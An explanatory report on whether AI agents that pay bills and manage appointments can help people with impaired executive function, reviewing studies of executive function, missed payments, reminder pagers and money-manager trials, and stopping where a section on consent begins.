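# AI agents that handle bills, appointments and letters for people with impaired executive function

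## What goes wrong with paperwork, and what can an agent do about it?

Executive function is the set of mental processes that start, plan, order, switch between and check actions. Life administration, which includes bills, appointments, forms and correspondence, takes a good deal of it. These tasks arrive at irregular times with deadlines set by other people, and finishing one usually brings no reward beyond avoiding a penalty. Many people with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), a brain injury, a stroke, early dementia or depression can explain exactly what a bill requires and still not pay it.

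During 2026 Google, OpenAI and Meta each released an AI agent to the general public. An agent here means an AI system that not only answers questions but also acts in the user's accounts, for example by reading mail, booking appointments, writing letters or paying bills. It could take over much of the work that people with impaired executive function find hardest. How much this would help depends on which part of the work goes wrong, and for whom.

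### Executive function and the conditions that impair it

*Executive Functions* (Diamond, 2013) describes the mental processes people need when relying on habit or instinct would be unwise or impossible. Diamond identifies three core processes. Inhibition means holding back an impulse or shutting out a distraction, which includes staying at a dull task when something more pleasant is available. Working memory means keeping information in mind while using it. Cognitive flexibility, or switching, means changing approach when the demands change. Planning, reasoning and problem solving build on these three. All of these processes take effort, and it is easier for people to carry on with what they were already doing.

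Clinicians often divide executive function differently. *Executive Functions and Conceptual Models* (Petretto, 2026) presents Diamond's list alongside an older model by the neuropsychologist Muriel Lezak, who described a cycle: form a goal, plan how to reach it, act, then monitor the result and correct it. Psychologists still disagree about whether executive function is one system or several related ones. Lezak's cycle is more useful for paperwork because it has an obvious place for getting started (initiation) and for noticing whether the task was done properly (self-monitoring).

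Paperwork also requires prospective memory, which is remembering to do something at a later time or event. Smith-Spark and Gordon (2022), in *Automaticity and Executive Abilities in Developmental Dyslexia*, divide it into remembering at the right moment that something is due and remembering what it is. Passing a post-box reminds someone to post the letter in their bag, but paying a bill by the end of the week has no such cue. *Temporal dynamics*, a systematic review of these time-based tasks, groups paying bills with taking medication and remembering a birthday.

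A highly intelligent person can still be bad at paperwork. *The Paradox of the Frontal Lobe Paradox* (Newstead, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) describes the case of EVR, an accountant who lost parts of both frontal lobes to surgery. His IQ stayed above 130 and he scored well even on some standard tests of executive function, but he could no longer do his job adequately, and quite simple tasks took him hours. Neuropsychologists call this a knowing-doing dissociation, meaning that the patient can describe a sensible course of action but then fails to carry it out. One explanation is that tests in a clinic provide clear rules, which are mostly missing from daily life at home.

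The evidence for the dissociation is thinner than its fame suggests. Newstead and colleagues searched widely and found 28 relevant documents. Half of the academic ones were well over thirty years old, and many of the recent ones were position papers that relied on the same few case studies, published between 1936 and 1986. EVR's pattern exists, but nobody has a good estimate of how common it is in such a clear-cut form.

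Group studies also support separating executive function from intelligence, though less dramatically. Roca, Manes and colleagues (2013), in *Intelligence and executive functions in frontotemporal dementia*, report that in their earlier work with frontal patients, lower general intelligence fully explained poor scores on card sorting and verbal fluency, but multitasking scores stayed low after the researchers corrected for intelligence. Handling a pile of post seems much closer to multitasking than to card sorting. *Cognitive correlates of attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder in children and adolescents* compared young people with IQs of 120 or more with others of average intelligence, and found that the gap between those with and without ADHD was mostly as wide in the high-IQ group.

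People can have trouble dealing with paperwork they understand, but some also have trouble understanding it. *Strengths and Weaknesses of Everyday Financial Knowledge and Judgment Skills* (Koerts, Bangma and colleagues, 2023) compared 45 German adults with ADHD and 47 without it on a 38-item assessment of everyday money matters. The ADHD group did worse on nine items. Several were about noticing and organising, such as being aware that bills had arrived or keeping a reserve for surprises. Others were closer to comprehension, such as comparing medical insurance plans or knowing what one's assets are. The groups were small and the statistical threshold was strict, so the study may have missed differences on the other 29 items. A person may understand an electricity bill and still need help understanding an insurance renewal.

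The conditions that impair executive function run very different courses. ADHD is lifelong and fairly stable. *Complex Prospective Memory in Adults with Attention Deficit Hyperactivity Disorder* reports repeated findings of impaired working memory, inhibition, switching and planning in adults, and notes that researchers had paid little attention to prospective memory. *The Relationship Between Organization in Time, Executive Functions, and Quality of Life* found that adults with ADHD had more trouble with metacognition, which its questionnaire defines as starting, planning, organising and monitoring, than with controlling impulses and emotions. Participants needed at least one executive deficit to take part, so the study cannot show how common such deficits are. People with a stable condition still have bad weeks. Diamond lists stress, poor sleep, loneliness and lack of exercise as factors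 that can each impair anyone's executive function.

A brain injury or a stroke does its damage at once. The person may then partly recover, and usually levels off unless there is another injury. *Hayling and stroop tests tap dissociable deficits and network-level neural correlates* puts executive dysfunction at up to 50% of stroke survivors, while *Walking Ability Associated with Executive Dysfunction in Patients with Stroke* gives a range of roughly 47–75%. Differences in tests and patients probably account for most of the spread. The Hayling paper also describes an initiation deficit, in which patients struggle to begin an action although they understand when and how to do it. Depression, which is on Diamond's list of disorders that impair executive function, tends to come in episodes, so the same person may keep up with their paperwork in May and have a drawer of unopened envelopes by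 November.

Dementias get worse over time, so an arrangement for handling bills could stop suiting someone with Alzheimer's disease within two years, even if it would suit someone with ADHD for twenty. In Alzheimer's, memory usually goes first, but Petretto notes that trouble with planning, flexibility and self-correction often appears early as well and interferes with managing money. Spíndola and Brucki (2011), in *Prospective memory in Alzheimer's disease and Mild Cognitive Impairment*, reviewed two decades of studies and found prospective memory significantly impaired both in Alzheimer's and in the milder impairment that can precede it. In frontotemporal dementia, executive problems dominate from the start. Lewy body disease also fluctuates as it progresses, with spells of confusion between clearer periods.

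### One bill, from the doormat to the folder

Suppose an electricity bill arrives by post on the 3rd of the month and is due by the 24th. Matching each step in paying it to a mental process helps show where things go wrong, though the matches are inferred from the definitions and not established by experiment.

Somebody has to notice the envelope among the catalogues and circulars. This takes selective attention, which Diamond counts as a form of inhibition because it means ignoring the rest of the pile.

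Opening a letter takes thirty seconds and no knowledge, but it requires the ability to start a task and the restraint to stop doing something more enjoyable. A person who expects bad news has another reason to put it off.

Understanding the bill mostly takes reading and arithmetic, with some working memory to compare last month's figure with this month's. Intelligence is most useful at this step, and many people with impaired executive function need little help with it.

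An ordinary bill leaves little to decide. But if the bill is double the usual amount, the person could pay it, dispute the meter reading or ask for instalments. Comparing these options takes mental flexibility and some planning around payday.

People seldom pay a bill at the moment they decide to. Someone who decides on the 3rd to pay when their wages come in on the 20th has to remember for seventeen days with nothing around them as a reminder. Making the payment can then involve finding the account number, logging in, resetting a forgotten password, fetching a code from the phone and going back to the right page. Each of these steps adds to the load on working memory and gives the person another chance to get distracted.

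Checking means finding out whether the payment went out in the right amount and reached the right company. This is Lezak's monitoring stage, and a lapse in it is hard for the person to notice because they believe the job is finished.

Filing a document helps only months later, if ever, when the person needs it for a dispute or a tax return. Understood's *Everyday challenges for people who struggle with executive function* recommends clear folders with one sleeve per document, so that the person can see every document at a glance and doesn't have to remember where each one is.

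A bill gets from doormat to folder only if the person completes all seven steps. If they managed each step 95% of the time, and the steps were independent, about 70% of bills would get there (0.95⁷). At 99% per step, 93% would. Real lapses are surely not independent, since a bad fortnight will affect several bills at every stage, so failures probably come in clusters, with quiet months in between. Either way, a modest weakness at each step is enough to make a household look chaotic from outside, and fixing only one step can leave most of the problem in place.

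### How much harm missed paperwork does

The best figures come from credit reports, because lenders log late payments whether or not the borrower remembers them. In *Financial Presentation of Alzheimer Disease and Related Dementias*, Nicholas, Langa and colleagues (2021) linked US credit reports from 1999 to 2018 to the health claims of 81,364 people on Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans. All of them lived alone, so no spouse could have taken over the bills unnoticed. At some point, 27,302 of them were diagnosed with dementia. The researchers counted a payment as missed once the account was at least 30 days overdue, and compared the rate of missed payments each quarter between people who were diagnosed and similar people who never were.

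Six years before diagnosis, people who were later diagnosed with dementia were already missing payments slightly more often than people who weren't (7.7% against 7.3%). By the quarter after diagnosis, the gap had grown to 7.9% against 6.9%. Subprime credit scores (below 620) became more common among them about two and a half years before diagnosis. To check whether the cost of being ill explained the pattern, Nicholas and colleagues ran the same analysis on arthritis, glaucoma and hip fracture, and found no rise in missed payments beforehand. Missed payments did rise before heart attacks, but only in the final year.

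Newer work suggests the effect is larger. In *The financial consequences of undiagnosed memory disorders*, Gresenz, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) matched credit files to Medicare records for 2.4 million people by Social Security number, whereas Nicholas and colleagues had to match on location and date of birth. They followed changes within each person over time as well as differences between people. A year before diagnosis, the probability of being behind on a payment was 1.5 percentage points above baseline, a relative increase of 19.5%. For people living alone, their estimates were two to three times those of Nicholas and colleagues before diagnosis and more than four times as large at diagnosis. They attribute this partly to wrong matches in the older data, which would make a real effect look smaller, so the 2021 figures are better read as a minimum. Couples were only partly protected.

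Both sets of numbers are small in absolute terms. An extra 1.5 points is about one more person in 67 behind on an account in a given quarter, and the implied total still leaves roughly nine in ten people up to date a year before their diagnosis. The timing is worrying, because for years nobody, including the person, has a reason to think anything needs watching.

*ADHD, financial distress, and suicide in adulthood* (Beauchaine, Ben-David and Bos, 2020) used mental health data on the whole Swedish population, 11.55 million people, and credit data for a random sample of 189,267. It controlled for other psychiatric conditions, substance use, education and income. People with ADHD began adulthood with normal default rates, but the rates had climbed steeply by middle age. *Financial distress linked to suicide risk in people with ADHD* (2020), a summary from Ohio State University, where two of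 the researchers were based, reports that the default risk of people with ADHD peaked at more than six times the general population's by age 40. It also reports that adults with ADHD were over four times as likely to have bank overdrafts, unpaid road taxes or unpaid alimony.

Financial distress was also associated with a fourfold higher risk of suicide among people with ADHD, and among the men who died by suicide, debts had grown over the preceding three years. Debt may have contributed to despair, or a worsening illness may have caused both. A prescription for ADHD medication made no visible difference to people's finances, although the researchers could not tell who had actually taken the drugs.

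In a much smaller study, Koerts and colleagues found that 12 of 45 participants with ADHD (27%) had faced legal action for debt in the past five years, compared with 1 of 47 without it. The ADHD group also had a much lower median gross income, at €15,000–25,000 compared with €35,000–45,000. Income had no significant effect within either group, but the groups were too small to detect a moderate one.

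Gresenz and colleagues list forgotten payments and difficulty dealing with interruptions to automatic payment among the likely channels of this harm, and an agent could plausibly help with both. They also list spending behaviour, so some of the mortgage arrears they saw may come from people who had already overextended themselves. In Sweden, adults with ADHD kept applying for credit and lenders kept refusing them, which may reflect a lack of money as much as a lack of follow-through. Paying every bill on its due date does not help someone who cannot afford the bill, and may even overdraw the account. None of these studies measured executive function directly, so it is unknown how much of the harm comes from failing to start, remember or check.

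Data on late credit payments also cover only one kind of paperwork. They leave out missed hospital appointments and unanswered letters about benefits, which may well matter more to the person than a late card payment.

Teaching people about money seems unlikely to close the gap. Koerts and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which financial education had only weak effects on behaviour, partly because the effects faded with time. We would expect this if much of the difficulty is in carrying out financial tasks rather than understanding them.

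### Reminding, prompting and doing

Some kinds of help with a bill take over much more of the work than others. A reminder signals that the bill is due, a prompt guides the person as they carry out each step in order, and an agent carries out the steps for them.

A reminder substitutes for the part of prospective memory that brings an intention back on time. It doesn't address an initiation deficit, because the person already knew what they had to do. Prompting goes further by supplying the plan and sparing working memory, but the person still has to carry out each step. Automatic payment is an old and limited way of doing the task for them. It handles only the payment, by a fixed rule, without reading anything. Understood recommends it and adds that the user will still need to check the account every so often. Unlike automatic payment, an agent can read the letter and adjust what it does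 to fit.

| Step | Reminder | Prompt | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | No help, unless someone has already entered the bill | No help | Can pick the bill out of an inbox |
| Opening | Brings the task to mind | Cuts it down to one small action | Opens an email; needs a photo or scan of a paper letter |
| Understanding | No help | Points to the amount and the due date | Summarises the bill and compares it with earlier ones |
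| Deciding | No help | Lists the options | Recommends one, or chooses |
| Paying | Alert on the due date | Leads through the payment screens | Pays, given access to a card or account |
| Checking | Alert to look at the statement | Lists what to compare | Looks for the receipt and matches the sums |
| Filing | Alert to file the bill | Names the folder | Saves and labels the document |

The right-hand column lists what an agent with suitable access could do, and the products of late 2026 cover these tasks unevenly. Google has described its product in the most detail. *Put Gemini to work for you* (Woodward, 2026) announced on 17 November that Tasks, the mode in which the Gemini assistant acts for the user, was now free in six countries. It started in May as a feature for paying subscribers called Gemini Spark, according to *Gemini can now handle task requests for free, including calls to businesses*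 (Steele, 2026). *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that it draws on the user's emails, calendar, passwords, photos, files and payment cards. To start a task, a user can switch the app from Chat to Task, send a text message or forward an email.

In the United States, Gemini also pays by card using digital tokens and phones businesses, in all but five states according to *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* (Rijo, 2026). It asks the user before it gives out payment details. Woodward's example of a bill was a surprise electricity charge of $389. Gemini went through past statements and traced the increase to the heat pump, which was coming on at about 4 p.m., when power was most expensive. That is impressive help, but understanding a bill is the step that people with executive difficulties tend to need least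 help with, and the bill still has to be paid.

Bonifacic (2026), in *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*, reported the launch of OpenAI's Dots in September and said that control of several agents at once would follow. Fortune (December 2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, describes Dots as able to browse the web, send email and make purchases proactively, through whatever accounts the user connects. These abilities are enough to answer a letter or settle a bill, but they don't show how reliably Dots would do either. Meta's Muse shops for its users where retailers allow it, though Steele notes that Amazon has blocked it. CNA (October 2026), in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as saying that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse accounts within a month and a half.

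In Woodward's other example, as Newsroom America and Steele relate it, the engine warning light came on in his family's 2019 Honda minivan. He asked Gemini, which already had access to his calendar, to call the two nearest dealerships and book an early service appointment for the Friday. It found them on Google Maps, called both at the same time, said immediately that it was an AI, and waited on hold. It then booked a time that fitted his calendar and entered the appointment there, all in under five minutes.

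In terms of the steps needed to handle a bill, the agent did the planning, made the calls, waited through the tedious queue and compared the answers. That is a large part of the work that would otherwise have relied on Woodward's executive function. He still had to notice the light, decide that it mattered, give the instruction and bring the car in on Friday, with the calendar entry only as a reminder.

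People outside the companies describe similar gains. In CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks*, Megan Roszak, a business founder and mother of twins, says that her agent, Fo, booked an appointment with her electric company, saving her several calls and about 40 minutes. It also handled returns of online purchases, which she used to neglect, and she got $250 back. Nothing suggests that Roszak has any impairment, but the returns are an example of knowing what to do and not doing it. Stories like hers and Woodward's show that agents can do these errands, but they come from a satisfied customer and the executive responsible for the product, so they cannot show how often an attempt fails.

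In all of Woodward's examples, a person saw the problem and then asked for help. Someone who finds it hard to start tasks can also put off asking, even though it is a much smaller task than phoning a garage. An agent that acts proactively, as Fortune describes Dots, could find the bill in the inbox and start on it without a request. That would reach people who never get as far as asking, but the agent would also be working in their accounts on something they had not asked it to do on that occasion.

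## Do reminders and paid helpers work?

Researchers have tested electronic reminders since the 1990s, and a few have run trials of helpers who manage another person's money. The evidence for reminders is stronger. People with brain injuries do noticeably more of what they meant to do when they are reminded, at least when someone else sets the reminders. The evidence on money helpers comes mainly from addiction treatment, so it is a poor match for people with ADHD who leave their letters unopened, but it does show how people react to handing over part of their finances.

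### Reminders that someone else sets

An engineer in California whose son had a head injury developed a paging system called NeuroPage with a neuropsychologist. Office staff enter the user's schedule, and at the right time the pager beeps or vibrates and displays a short message. The user only has to carry the pager and read the messages.

In *Evaluation of NeuroPage*, Wilson, Evans and colleagues (1997) tested the NeuroPage pager with 15 people who had serious everyday memory problems. Some had damaged memories, while others had frontal lobe damage that left them unable to plan and organise. The researchers used an ABA design, recording how often each person managed their target tasks without the pager, then with it, then without it again. Each person was compared only with themselves, so the targets could differ from person to person. All 15 did significantly better with the pager than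 before they had it.

In 2001 the same group reported a randomised crossover trial with 143 people aged 8 to 83, most of whom had a head injury or stroke. After a two-week baseline, some received the pager immediately and others waited seven weeks. The wait helps separate the pager's effect from the effects of time and of taking part in a study. More than 80% of those who completed the trial were significantly more successful at everyday activities, such as taking medication and keeping appointments, while they had the pager than at baseline. Most of them still showed an improvement seven weeks after returning it.

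That 80% is a share of people, not of tasks. Fish, Manly and Wilson (2007), in *Long-term compensatory treatment of organizational deficits in a patient*, put the average gain in goals attained across the two trials at 30%. That would be a worthwhile gain from a pager whether it means 30 percentage points or 30% of the starting level. Someone who used to manage five in ten tasks would now manage eight in the first case and between six and seven in the second.

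*Evaluation of NeuroPage as a memory aid for people with Multiple Sclerosis*, by Goodwin, Lincoln and colleagues, reports a trial with 38 people who had multiple sclerosis. For two months, they received reminders they had chosen themselves. For another two months, they received texts about things like news and sport, normally at the same times of day, because people might do better with a pager simply from enjoying the messages or being kept alert by the buzzing. They forgot 9% of the tasks in their diaries with the reminders and 31% with the other texts. They were also less distressed while getting reminders.

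However, Goodwin and colleagues found no difference on a general questionnaire about everyday memory slips. Reminders seem to have helped only with the tasks they mentioned, which is roughly what we should expect. This matters for paperwork because nobody can schedule a reminder for a letter they don't know is coming. The participants also knew which texts they were getting and filled in the diaries themselves, which may have made the reminders look more effective than they were. The researchers had to restart the trial because the messages at first failed to reach ten people as planned.

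*AppReminders* (Jamieson, McClelland and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier meta-analysis by Jamieson's group, which pooled studies of prompting technology for people with memory difficulties. The technology improved memory performance compared with usual practice or a paper diary, with an effect size of d = 1.27 (n = 147). The statistic d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. By convention 0.8 is large, so 1.27 is very large. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with prompts would do better than about 90% of people without them.

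We can't work out how many more tasks get done from an effect size alone, because that also depends on how much people's success rates vary. An effect of d = 1.27 would mean about 25 extra tasks in every hundred if the standard deviation were 20 percentage points, and about 13 if it were 10. A total of 147 people is also small for a meta-analysis, so the true effect could be a good deal smaller or larger.

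Most of these people had brain injuries or strokes. *Technologies to Support Community-Dwelling Persons With Dementia*, a position paper, points out that only a few participants in the randomised NeuroPage trial had dementia. It also lists several other prompting devices that seemed to help people with dementia, and one that had no effect on quality of life, possibly because it kept breaking down. I would not assume that the NeuroPage results apply to someone whose memory is getting worse each year.

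### One patient, two kinds of reminder

Fish and colleagues describe a woman, R.P., whose difficulty resembles the trouble that people with impaired executive function have with bills. A brain haemorrhage at 42 damaged both her frontal lobes but left her general intelligence and memory in the average range. In one test she had 15 minutes to try five simple tasks, none of which she could finish in that time. She could explain the aim correctly before and after the test, but she tried only two tasks, even though the examiner reminded her of the aim halfway through. At home she knew she should take her medication and wanted to, but often didn't.

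Fish and colleagues studied a woman who, ten years after her first treatment, took about five hours to get ready in the morning. They tried a paper checklist, then a pager that sent 14 messages a day, then both together, with periods of no help in between. The pager greatly improved all three of her targets, which were a shorter morning routine, a shorter evening routine and taking her medication unprompted. The checklist worked much less consistently. Her husband kept the records and knew which aid she was using, which may have biased them, but the differences were large.

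Psychologists distinguish "pulse" intentions, which are tied to a particular moment, such as watching a programme at 8 p.m., from "step" intentions, which can be done at any point in a longer period, such as phoning the bank some time today. Earlier NeuroPage studies mostly dealt with pulses. Paying a bill due by the 24th is a step, and people find it harder to attach a cue to a step than to a pulse. The pager helped R.P. with steps as well, and Fish and colleagues suggest that the messages made her stop and review what she was supposed to be doing.

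R.P. used a pager successfully for about five years after her first treatment. She and her husband then replaced it with an electronic organiser that she programmed herself, hoping it would make her more independent. It was somewhat useful for a while, but then she stopped using it.

Fish and colleagues think the reason may have been the burden of setting her own reminders. Her husband's explanation was that the pager's messages felt to her as if they came from another person, and the organiser's didn't. If the problem was the burden of setting reminders, an AI agent that finds the tasks and sets the reminders itself would remove it. If R.P. responded to the pager because she felt that a person was expecting something of her, she might not respond to an agent in the same way. One case can't show which explanation is right.

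### Reminders that people set for themselves

Most people with a smartphone already have a reminder system, but most have to enter the reminders themselves. In *AppReminders*, Jamieson and colleagues compared two reminder apps, Google Calendar and ApplTree, in people with brain injuries in and around Glasgow. ApplTree was designed for people with brain injuries, so it breaks setting a reminder into small steps and from time to time prompts users to consider whether they need to set any.

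The researchers struggled to keep people in the trial. Clinics considered 285 patients and referred 63, of whom 39 enrolled. Ten left during the three weeks of baseline record-keeping, and seven of them said the logs, text messages and weekly calls were too demanding. The researchers randomised the remaining 29. Of these, 19 learned to use their app and completed the follow-up, and only 14 used it at least once in each of the three follow-up weeks. The training wasn't much of an obstacle, since nearly everyone who reached it could learn the app in one session of about an hour.

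The 19 people who finished scored 60% on the main measure of memory performance both before they had an app and afterwards. The trial was a pilot, too small to detect a moderate benefit, and it had no group without an app, so it doesn't show that reminder apps are useless. Many participants said that keeping a daily log had also helped them remember, and it probably had. On the logged tasks alone they scored 86% before anyone had an app, which left little room to improve. ApplTree users gained 13 points on that part of the measure while Google Calendar users stayed level. But ApplTree users had started lower, and the difference disappeared under a revised scoring system that gave credit for remembering without a prompt from someone else.

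The more useful finding for designing agents is that people may forget to set reminders. Jamieson and colleagues cite their earlier survey, in which people with brain injuries forgot, or did not realise, that they needed to enter reminders. Some participants in the 2023 trial also reported forgetting to use the app to set one. The researchers conclude that the people who could benefit most from this technology find it hardest to use.

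Setting a reminder is itself a small administrative task. Before the reminder can help, the person has to notice that something will need doing, stop what they are doing, open the app and enter the right date. Someone who forgets to do this can't reliably fix the problem with another reminder, because they would have to remember to set that one too. Others don't realise they need a reminder. They feel sure they will remember the bill, so they see no reason to write anything down.

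NeuroPage avoids this by having staff enter the schedule. ApplTree partly avoids it by asking its question unprompted. One participant said he found the question irritating at first but came to love it because it made him think of things he had forgotten. Another used ApplTree to set reminders for his seizure medication and said he was having fewer fits.

An agent that checks the inbox for bills without being asked could also help people who forget to set reminders or don't realise they need them. An agent that waits for instructions still depends largely on the user to notice and remember what needs doing. This difference is probably the best argument for proactive agents for this group, but it is an inference from studies of calendars and pagers.

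Reminder systems that seem to work often include support from people. Andreassen, Hemmingsson and colleagues (2020), in *Feasibility of an Intervention for Patients with Cognitive Impairment*, gave eight Swedish rehabilitation patients a digital calendar called RemindMe, which sends texts that the user has to answer. One patient liked being able to tell from the replies whether they had taken their insulin, but others saw no point in replying. Some patients scheduled too many reminders at first and needed help cutting back. Each patient also discussed the calendar weekly for two months with an occupational therapist or a research assistant, and the whole programme took about four hours per patient. Because the study had no comparison group, it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the texts and how much from the conversations.

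### What exists for planning, starting and ADHD

Reminders address one part of executive function. *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Assistive Technology for Executive Function Support* (Bould, Tate and colleagues, 2023), a plan for a study of up to ten people with brain injuries, reviews earlier research and finds the strongest evidence in a small number of randomised trials of reminders for prospective memory. Few studies had looked at technology for other executive functions. One exception was Sofihub, a home system that plays recorded prompts at set times or when its sensors detect movement. It had shown some early promise for people who have trouble getting started, but its prompts were for tasks such as showering and putting the bins out.

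There is even less evidence for ADHD. *Preliminary Results of a Scoping Review on Assistive Technologies for Adults* (Tan, Jost and colleagues, January 2026) reports a search that returned 3,538 papers, 46 of them relevant. Most described ways to treat or train people, such as therapy apps and attention games. Only ten concerned assistive tools, which help with a task rather than treat or train the person, and only two of those ten tested whether the tool was effective. In the largest category, therapy and education about ADHD, 12 of 17 papers tested effectiveness.

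Tan and colleagues searched Scopus and two computing databases for papers in English, so they may have missed some clinical trials. They also didn't grade the quality of the studies they found. Still, two effectiveness tests is very few for a condition that affects an estimated 2–4% of adults. Some of the ten tools were for students, and many of the others tracked the user's own behaviour. Someone with ADHD can learn very little from these studies about whether a tool will get their bills paid.

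Some reminder tools now use language models. *Extending LLM-based support for software engineers with ADHD* (Shah, de Souza Santos and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant called Tether 2.0. It tracks which window is open and how long the user has been idle, breaks a project into a checklist, and nudges the user back after a distraction. Like a bill reminder, it mostly prompts the user to act, though it also helps with coding and debugging by writing example code and suggesting fixes.

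Sixteen people with expertise in ADHD, software or both watched a video of Tether 2.0 and rated from 1 to 5 how well it could help. Their ratings averaged 4.00 for breaking work into steps and 3.81 for getting started, but only 3.31 for both staying focused and finishing. They rated the risk that it would become a distraction (3.19) slightly higher than the chance that people would adopt it (3.13). One software engineer with ADHD then used it for about two weeks and was much more positive, including about finishing.

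These opinions come mostly from people who had only watched a demonstration of the tool, and Shah and colleagues did not measure whether anybody got more work done. The pattern is still plausible, because a plan helps someone start a task more than it helps them finish the dull last part. With a bill, the last part includes the payment, so an agent that does the work should have its biggest advantage there over one that only explains how to do it.

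### People who handle someone else's money

Family members and paid helpers have long taken over bills for people who struggle with them, but trials of this help tend to involve people with serious mental illness or addictions. In the United States, some people on disability benefits have a representative payee, a person or organisation that receives the benefit and manages it for them. The authorities usually impose a payee on people they judge unable to manage their own money.

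Rosen, Carroll and colleagues (2009), in *A Randomized Controlled Trial of a Money Management-Based Substance Use Intervention*, describe the only randomised trial of payees they knew of. It assigned 184 veterans to either a payee programme referral or their usual treatment, and followed them for a year. Veterans in the payee group used drugs or alcohol in fewer months and rated their money management significantly better. They also got extensive help from case managers, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement was due to the payee.

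Rosen and colleagues tested a voluntary version called advisor-teller money management. The money manager offers to store the client's chequebook or bank card, helps the client plan a monthly budget, and encourages them to link their spending to their treatment goals. The trial randomised 85 veterans to this or to a budgeting workbook with some support. Only 41% of eligible veterans reached randomisation, and 36% refused outright.

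Most of the veterans who did take part were willing to hand over their chequebooks. Of the 44 with a money manager, 27 gave them up and another six did so but later took them back. They were much less willing to wait for money. The programme encouraged clients who wanted money outside the budget to wait two working days, but only five of the 44 ever agreed to a delay of even one day.

The programme did not significantly increase abstinence, which was already high in both groups, but clients with a money manager improved more on scores for the severity of drug and alcohol problems. They were also more likely to agree that they had planned a budget and kept to it. They did not feel more coerced than the comparison group, but one suspected that the money manager had caused him to be billed for his appointments, and another, who had schizophrenia, believed for a time that the veterans' health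 service had taken his money.

A second trial went further by letting clients deposit their money in an account that only the therapist could use. *Advisor-Teller Money Manager (ATM) Therapy for Substance Use Disorders* (2010) reports on 90 patients at a community mental health centre, most of them on disability benefits. Drug tests showed more abstinence from cocaine among patients with a money manager than in the comparison group (effect size 0.74), but the groups did not differ in drinking. Patients with a money manager attended an average of about 22 sessions, compared with three in the other group, so extra attention could explain some of the gain. Those who deposited their money were no more likely to stay off cocaine than those who didn't.

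There was more anger in this trial. One man had stopped taking his antipsychotic medication and become homeless. He came to a session to ask for his disability cheque, and when the money manager told him it hadn't arrived, he assaulted her. Ratings of paranoia and psychosis tended to rise more among patients with a money manager, but the differences fell just short of statistical significance. The researchers concluded that money management provokes strong feelings even when patients can leave whenever they like. *Principles of Money Management as a Therapy for Addiction* also reports that clients often experience it as coercive and adversarial.

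During the following year, 10 of the 47 patients with a money manager got a payee or a conservator (someone with legal control of a person's finances), compared with 2 of 43 in the other group. The researchers had not expected this. They had the impression that it mostly reflected a good experience, and five of the ten had got on well with their therapist and received a payee towards the end of the study. But two got one after their illness worsened, and three after clinicians or the benefits agency began to look more closely at their finances. Accepting a little help may make a person want more, but it may also make their difficulties more visible to people who can take control away from them.

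Teaching people to manage their own money would avoid these conflicts, but it doesn't seem to help much. *A Randomized Clinical Trial of a Money Management Intervention for Veterans* tested a single short course for veterans with psychiatric disabilities and found no overall benefit. Veterans who reported using the skills bought less on impulse, but they may already have been coping better.

The main outcomes in both advisor-teller trials were drug tests and reported drug or alcohol use, not whether bills were paid on time. Much of the friction arose because the helper was trying to restrain the client's spending. An agent that pays the gas bill isn't meant to restrain spending, and someone with ADHD who asked for it may feel only relief. I expect users would resent the agent if it started refusing or delaying payments they wanted to make.

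### From pagers and money managers to agents

Some people with ADHD already use agents. In Take Control ADHD's *The Age of Agents*, from November 2026, the podcaster Pete Wright says that his agent has begun telling him what his day holds before he asks. He says he is finishing things he had been putting off and that the useful work has substantially outweighed the mistakes. Wright has spent decades trying out organising systems and enjoys setting up software, so he is probably better at instructing an agent than most people with ADHD. His account is good evidence that an agent can help someone like him, but it doesn't show how often agents help or how serious their mistakes are.

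None of the trials described here tested an AI agent that handles bills and letters for people with impaired executive function, and the closest evidence is only loosely related. *Money and mental health*, a 2026 scoping review, notes that research on using machine learning to personalise digital mental health programmes still consists mostly of prototypes and feasibility studies.

The effect of a well-timed cue carries over best to agents. An agent can send a cue as easily as a pager can, and there is no obvious reason it would work less well, unless R.P.'s husband was right about the human presence. The trials also make it likely that help works better when the user doesn't have to set it up, though no study randomised people to either set their own reminders or have someone else set them. NeuroPage and AppReminders differed in too many other ways for a direct comparison.

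The benefit of doing the whole task for someone is harder to estimate. Suppose handling a bill takes seven steps, and a person manages six of them 95% of the time each but remembers to pay on the right day only half the time. If the steps are independent, they will complete all seven for about 37% of their bills. A reminder that raised the weakest step to 80% would bring this to 59%, which is a big gain, but about two bills in five would still go wrong. An agent could improve several steps at once, so it ought to do better. But these figures are hypothetical, and they leave out the agent's own errors.

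Those errors are the main reason why trials of reminders cannot replace trials of agents. If a pager fails, the user is usually no worse off than without one, but an agent that misreads an invoice can pay the wrong company. We cannot learn from the NeuroPage studies how often that would happen, or whether people would keep checking what the agent had done.

A useful trial could borrow Goodwin and colleagues' design. Each participant would have the full agent for some months and the same agent limited to sending reminders for an equal period. Banks and billers could supply the records of late payments, late fees and wrong payments, so participants wouldn't have to keep logs. Keeping logs led people to drop out of AppReminders and probably improved the memory of those who stayed. The researchers would also need to ask participants which of the agent's mistakes they had noticed.

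Recruiting through clinics would be slow. Jamieson and colleagues calculated that services would have to consider 1,086 patients for 72 to complete a full trial of their two apps, and that this would take about four years at the rate they had recruited. The companies that sell agents have millions of users and could find volunteers much faster.

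## Can someone consent to work they will lose track of?

An agent that opens letters and pays bills needs far more permission from its user than a pager does. Users tend to give all of it during set-up, as a standing permission that covers months of later actions nobody can yet list.

People with impaired executive function may gain more than anyone from such an arrangement. Most of them can give real consent to it, even though they are also more likely to forget its terms, stop reading its reports or lose track of it altogether. Their consent is much easier to defend on the day they give it than a year later.

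### What consent needs

Medical ethics has the most developed account of consent. According to Arrieta Valero's *Autonomies in Interaction* (2019), patients must act without outside pressure, know enough about the risks, benefits and alternatives, and have the capacity to weigh that information and express a choice. An arrangement that runs for years, unlike an operation that is over in a day, also requires that the person can withdraw.

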